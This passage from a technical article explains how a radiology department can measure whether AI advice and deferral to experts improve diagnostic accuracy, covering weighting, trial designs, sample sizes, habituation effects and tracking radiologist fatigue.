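h0 ≈ (1/n) · Σ (1 − Z_i) · Y_i / (1 − p_i)

Each easy scan with advice counts five times, because the system displayed advice on only one easy scan in five. Each hard scan with advice counts 1.25 times. The weighted averages are 80% and 77.5%, as they should be. Of 1,000 scans, 500 have advice, but the unequal weights reduce precision to about what 320 equally weighted answers would give.

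Weighting can't help where the probability is zero. Many systems follow a fixed rule, such as displaying the prediction whenever the model's confidence is above 80%, so their logs contain no unaided answers above that threshold and no assisted answers below it. Deferral creates a similar gap, because the radiologist never reads the scans assigned to the model. A department can fill both gaps by overriding the rule on a small, random share of scans. Weighting also fails when people choose for reasons the log doesn't record, for example when a radiologist clicks to reveal the prediction because something about the scan bothers her.

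A decision may also determine whether anyone learns the true outcome. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses it with a design that randomly assigns AI recommendations to cases, with probabilities that may depend on recorded features of the case. The design is single-blinded, so a recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human's decision.

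In radiology, a positive reading may lead to a biopsy, while a negative one leads to no follow-up test. If advice makes the radiologist call fewer scans positive, some of the extra misses may never be discovered, and her recorded accuracy will be higher than her true accuracy. The department can verify a random sample of negative readings. The people who establish the true diagnosis should not see the model's prediction.

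A department can also use its logs to learn a policy for giving advice. Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded interactions to estimate which action, such as showing or hiding a prediction, leads to the best results in each state, without running new trials. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this to two goals, accurate decisions and people's own learning about the subject. The learned policies consistently made people more accurate, but improved their learning only in specific instances. The approach suits situations where advice affects later judgements. It needs the same variety in the log as weighting does, because a log in which tired radiologists always saw the prediction contains no evidence about what they would do without it.

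### Four ways to collect both kinds of answer

| Design | What the department can estimate | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise display by case | The average effect of advice on each kind of case | Advice on earlier cases affects later answers |
| Randomise by expert | The effect of working with advice all the time, including acquired habits | Experts differ, and there are usually few of them |
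| Ask for an answer before and after advice | Which answers each expert changes, and so both adoption rates | Experts must form a first opinion they might otherwise skip |
| Repeat the case after a delay | Both answers from the same expert on the same case | Memory, and ordinary inconsistency between readings |

Randomising by case is the easiest design to run in a department with thousands of scans and a dozen radiologists. Each radiologist reads some scans with advice and some without, so differences in skill cancel out. The weakness is that no radiologist in such a trial gets advice on every scan.

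Wang and Baiocchi model what happens when people grow used to an algorithm. In one version, the more often an expert has recently seen advice, the more likely she is to agree with it. Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no and, whether the algorithm is right or wrong, advice raises her agreement with it by 10 percentage points if she has seen none recently and by 20 if she sees it every time. If the algorithm is right on 80% of scans, constant advice improves her accuracy by 12 points. In a trial that displays advice on a random half of the scans, her agreement rises by about 15 points and the measured improvement is only 9. On deferred scans where the algorithm is right 40% of the time, constant advice would lower her accuracy by 4 points, and the drop measured in the trial would be 3.

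Wang and Baiocchi prove that this kind of trial gives a biased estimate of the effect of constant advice whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with the number of assisted decisions. Behaviour can differ a lot depending on how often advice is displayed. Noti and Chen's participants accepted advice more than twice as often when it appeared on random cases as when it appeared on every case. A department can limit the problem by displaying advice in the trial about as often as it will in use.

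Randomising by expert avoids this, because one group always works with advice and the other never does. It captures the total effect but doesn't explain it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore add experts who start to receive advice partway through and others who lose it partway through. Suppose that in the sixth month the groups are right on these shares of scans:

- 75% for radiologists who have never had advice
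- 78% for those who have always had it
- 80% for those who receive it for the first time that month
- 72% for those who have just lost it

The total effect of advice is then +3 points. The immediate effect is +5, but repeated exposure has reduced it by 2, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. Radiologists who have just lost the advice after months with the model score 3 points lower than colleagues who never had it, a "skilling effect" of −3. This matters for deferral because a department that later hides the prediction would not get its old unaided accuracy back.

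Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design, since the start and stop dates are staggered. They also calculate how many experts to put in each group to minimise the worst-case error across the four effects. With only two periods, their formulas assign about 31% of experts to never having advice, 25% to always having it, 25% to starting in the second period and 18% to stopping then. More periods need more groups. Twelve monthly periods would require at least 24 radiologists even with one in each group, which is more than many single departments have. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes over time.

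Asking a radiologist for an answer before and after advice shows directly which answers she changed. Agarwal and colleagues did this in one part of their radiology experiment. The method is less realistic for a radiologist who normally opens the scan with the prediction beside it, because she must now commit to an answer first. She may also look less carefully the first time if she knows she will get a second chance. Some people correct themselves on a second look without any advice, so the department also needs a comparison set of scans that she reads twice with the prediction hidden both times. Noti and Chen found that people who kept seeing an algorithm's estimates began to shift their first answers towards those estimates, so an answer given before advice is not always unaided.

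Repeating a case after a delay avoids the forced first opinion. The same radiologist reads the scan once with the prediction and once without, in random order, with enough time between readings to forget the scan. But if she would change her diagnosis on 8% of repeated scans anyway, some of those changes will look like adopted or rejected advice. This doesn't bias the average difference between h1 and h0, but it distorts the adoption rates. Repeating a few scans under the same conditions shows how often her diagnosis changes anyway. Paired answers would also supply the separate error rates that the method of Montreuil and colleagues needs.

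### How many cases a department needs

The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p0 and p1, at 5% significance and 80% power is

n per arm = 7.85 · [p0 · (1 − p0) + p1 · (1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If the radiologist is right on 75% of scans without advice, detecting a rise to 80% takes about 1,100 scans with advice and 1,100 without. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 1,250 of each. A round figure for a 5-point change is therefore 1,200 per arm, and the department needs that many for every kind of scan on which it wants a separate answer. Ten kinds of scan would take 24,000 readings. Halving the difference to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the number.

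These figures assume independent answers. Scans read by the same radiologist share her skill and habits, so they carry less information than the same number read by different people. When a trial randomises by expert, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of scans per radiologist and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two answers from the same person. With 60 scans each and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.18. Each arm then needs about 2,600 scans and 44 radiologists. Randomising by case largely avoids this penalty, because it compares each radiologist with herself. Some of the penalty remains if advice helps some radiologists and harms others.

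For the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues originally planned to collect 20,000 judgements under each of four policies, ten from each of 2,000 participants. They calculated that this would be enough to detect a difference of 1.4 percentage points. They planned another 45,000 judgements to estimate V, the accuracy curve, with a standard error of no more than 2 points in each of 21 score bands.

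A paired design, which collects an answer with and without advice on every scan, needs far fewer scans. Suppose advice turns a wrong answer into a right one on 10% of scans and a right one into a wrong one on 5%, for a net gain of 5 points. A department would need about 470 scans to detect that gain with a paired design, compared with about 2,200 if it collected one answer per scan.

The department also needs much less data if it only wants to know who should answer. Routing depends on h1(x) and c(x), and the department can estimate c(x) without using expert time by running the model on every scan with a known diagnosis. If it already knows c(x) precisely, it can detect a 5-point gap between the model's accuracy and the advised radiologist's with about 600 scans, all read with the prediction displayed. It needs unaided answers only if it can also choose to hide the prediction, or if it wants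 to know why the radiologist's accuracy changed.

### Measuring the effect of deferral itself

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) set out to estimate something close to the gap between h1(x) and c(x). They treat deferral as the intervention. The two potential outcomes for each case are whether the model would be right and whether the human would be.

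If the model's predictions on deferred cases are available, the department can measure the effect of deferral without an experiment. The effect is the human's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the model's accuracy on the same cases. Researchers usually report how much deferral improves the whole system instead, which makes the effect look small when the system defers few cases. On CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday images labelled by crowdworkers, deferring about a tenth of the images improved accuracy by 26.5 points on those images and by less than 3 points across all images.

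On galaxy photographs, deferral lowered accuracy on the deferred cases when the system deferred more than about 30% of all images, and made no significant difference at lower rates. On chest X-rays, deferring about 20% of scans improved accuracy on them by 20.9 points. The gain was 26.2 points among men, but smaller and not statistically significant among women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. This conclusion is too strong, because a gain too small to detect in a limited sample may still be real, but the results are a good reason to check groups separately.

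When the model's predictions on deferred cases are missing, perhaps because the system's owner won't release them to an auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the policy gives each scan a score and defers those that score above 0.6. Scans at 0.59 and 0.61 should be almost equally difficult, so if accuracy jumps at 0.6, the change of decision-maker probably caused it. The estimate applies only to scans near the threshold, but those are the ones a small change in the threshold would reassign. The department should defer more if accuracy is higher just above the threshold, and less if it is lower. The method needs many scans close to the threshold. It found clear effects on synthetic data, but most of the estimates on the real datasets were not significant.

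A department could apply the same idea to advice by displaying the system's prediction only above some confidence level. The jump in the radiologist's accuracy at that level then estimates h1 − h0 there, even though the display isn't randomized.

When a hospital displays the prediction on deferred scans, the radiologist's recorded accuracy is assisted accuracy, so comparing it with the model's accuracy gives a direct estimate of h1 − c. This comparison can't show what she would have done without the display. It also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the answer to another, and the galaxy experiment with skewed lists gives reason to doubt that. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

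### Experts with few labels

A policy that chooses between individual radiologists needs an accuracy estimate for each, but a new member of staff may have only a handful of readings. One remedy is to combine her record with the group's. Suppose a department's radiologists are right on 75% of scans on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between individuals, and a newcomer has been right on 12 of her first 20. Twenty readings are weak evidence, so the best estimate gives a weight of about 0.21 to her 60% and 0.79 to the group's 75%, for a result of about 72%. If she were still at 60% after 200 scans, the weight on her record would be 0.73 and the estimate would fall to about 64%.

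Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, do something similar with a neural network that can learn patterns of skill. From a small set of images, their true labels and the labels an expert gave, the network produces a numerical summary of the expert, which it uses to predict whether she would be right on a new image. Ramgolam and colleagues then apply the network to the whole training set to create an artificial answer for every image, and train the deferral policy on those answers. The policy needs only a few of a new expert's past answers to adapt to her.

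They tested this on CIFAR-10 with as few as 20 labelled images per expert, and reported that policies trained on the artificial answers rapidly approached the performance of those trained on every expert's actual answers. But all ten experts were simulated. Each was always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two, a far simpler pattern than a real person's mistakes are likely to follow.

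Real people seem harder to predict than simulated experts. In *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, Raman and Yee (2021) trained a model of human accuracy on pooled answers and then adjusted it to one person. This improved predictions for simulated experts, but for 11 real annotators, adjusting the model on 100 images per person did not consistently beat the pooled model.

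Neither study displayed advice, and artificial answers derived from unaided labels, even 50,000 of them, would still describe unaided experts. To pool data on assisted accuracy, the department would also have to record what the screen displayed for each example. It could then estimate the typical effect of advice from everyone's data and adjust that estimate for each radiologist as her own answers accumulate. The simple weighted average is probably the safer start, since it doesn't require her errors to follow a pattern that a network can learn from a few examples.

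### Tracking an expert whose accuracy changes

Even a good estimate of an expert's accuracy can go out of date, because accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method lets the deferral policy respond to such changes by using a recurrent network, which carries information forward through a sequence. The network takes each new image, along with whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome, and produces the deferral score. Training uses the same surrogate loss as before, with the expert's recent history as an extra input.

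In the main test, simulated experts labelled CIFAR-10 images in sessions of 50. Their accuracy rose and fell along curves taken from three real crowdworkers.

| How the expert's accuracy changed | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then a sharp fall late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| A brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
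| High for most of the session, then a decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The network kept most of the gain even without feedback about the expert. It had learned during training how expert accuracy usually changes over a session, so knowing how far the session had gone was nearly enough. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. During an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy, feedback added between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

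Replaying the three workers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. But Mou and colleagues chose these workers from an unusual group, the 18 out of 2,571 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. In a test on chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist followed a published pattern of fatigue over the working week. The researchers exaggerated this pattern because the realistic version was too small to change any deferral decisions.

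#### A shift caused by advice

Suppose the hospital starts to display predictions on deferred scans and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 57%, as in the earlier example of unequal adoption. A policy that tracks her recent accuracy could begin to give those scans to the model, but it would take a while to detect the drop reliably. Over ten deferred scans, she would get about two fewer right, which is little more than the ordinary variation between sets of ten.

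The policy could not be used to identify why the expert's accuracy had fallen, because tiredness, harder scans and bad advice all produce the same run of wrong answers. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the cause is bad advice, the department should hide the advice and keep sending her the scans, since giving them to the model would recover much less accuracy. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of past correctness alone may not fully capture biases such as anchoring, which depend on the content of the case. For example, advice that hurts her on hazy scans and helps her equally on others would leave her overall accuracy unchanged.

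Having the expert read a small random sample of deferred scans without the model's prediction would help separate the possible causes of a drop in her accuracy. If her accuracy falls only on scans with advice, the advice is probably responsible. If it also falls on scans without advice, the cause may be fatigue, harder cases, or a loss of skill from long use of the model.

Another approach predicts the drift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that an expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then declines as she handles more cases. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Only deferred cases add to her workload, so the policy can reserve her for the hard ones. The policy doesn't need feedback on whether her answers were right, but without it the policy can't detect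 a change that the assumed curve leaves out, such as the effect of a new display.

#### Outcomes known only for deferred cases

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers systems in which the true outcome may become known for every case, but the expert's answer is available only if the system requests it. A radiology department with such a system can track the model's accuracy on every scan, but the radiologist's only on the scans sent to her. If outcomes are also known only for deferred scans, the department can't tell whether the model is getting worse on the scans that aren't deferred.

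This can keep a policy from correcting a bad decision. Suppose poor advice lowers the radiologist's accuracy on hazy scans, the policy stops deferring them, and a redesigned screen then fixes the problem. No new data will show the improvement, because she no longer reads any hazy scans. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. Sending her a random 2% of 10,000 scans that would otherwise have gone to the model provides 200 answers, enough to estimate her accuracy on them to within about 6 percentage points.

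Late feedback is also less useful. In Mou and colleagues' tests, releasing outcomes only every ten cases cut the benefit of feedback for one expert from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the outcomes at random cut it only to 0.27. A diagnosis that takes three weeks to confirm can't help track fatigue over a morning, but it can still reveal a lasting shift, such as one caused by a new screen.

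### When to measure again

What a department has to measure again depends on which quantity the change affects.

| Change | Measure again | May still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Model accuracy and assisted accuracy | Unaided accuracy, and V if people respond to calibrated scores as before |
| New interface or wording | Assisted accuracy | Model accuracy |
| Deferral notice added, removed or reworded | Accuracy on deferred cases, with misses and false alarms counted separately | Model accuracy |
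| New staff | The newcomers' own accuracy with and without advice | The group's average, as a starting point |
| New threshold for deferring or displaying | Accuracy on the new mix of cases | Model accuracy on each kind of case |

When a model is retrained, the department needs new assisted answers even if the model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, because the model may now be wrong on different scans. If the model displays a calibrated score, the department can make a first forecast by combining the old V with the new scores, as Agarwal and colleagues did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It should check the forecast against a few hundred real readings before relying on it.

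The first weeks after a change may not be typical, since people are still learning how far to trust what they see. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how hard this learning is when people find out the truth after every decision. In the worst case, the number of decisions needed to reach a given average loss grows with the product of the number of confidence levels the AI displays and the number the person distinguishes in her own confidence. By that measure, a screen with 100 levels could take about 33 times as long to learn as one with three. The number of AI levels stops mattering if the AI's confidence and the person's are aligned, meaning that a condition never becomes less likely when either is more confident that it is present.

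Some changes are unannounced, so a department also needs a continuous check. If it defers 10,000 scans a year and hides the prediction on a random 10% of them, after a year it can detect a difference between assisted and unaided accuracy of at least about 4 points. After three months, the difference would have to be at least about 8 points. Hiding the advice on those 1,000 scans results in about 50 fewer correct diagnoses a year if the advice raises accuracy by 5 points, and about 50 more if it lowers accuracy by the same amount.
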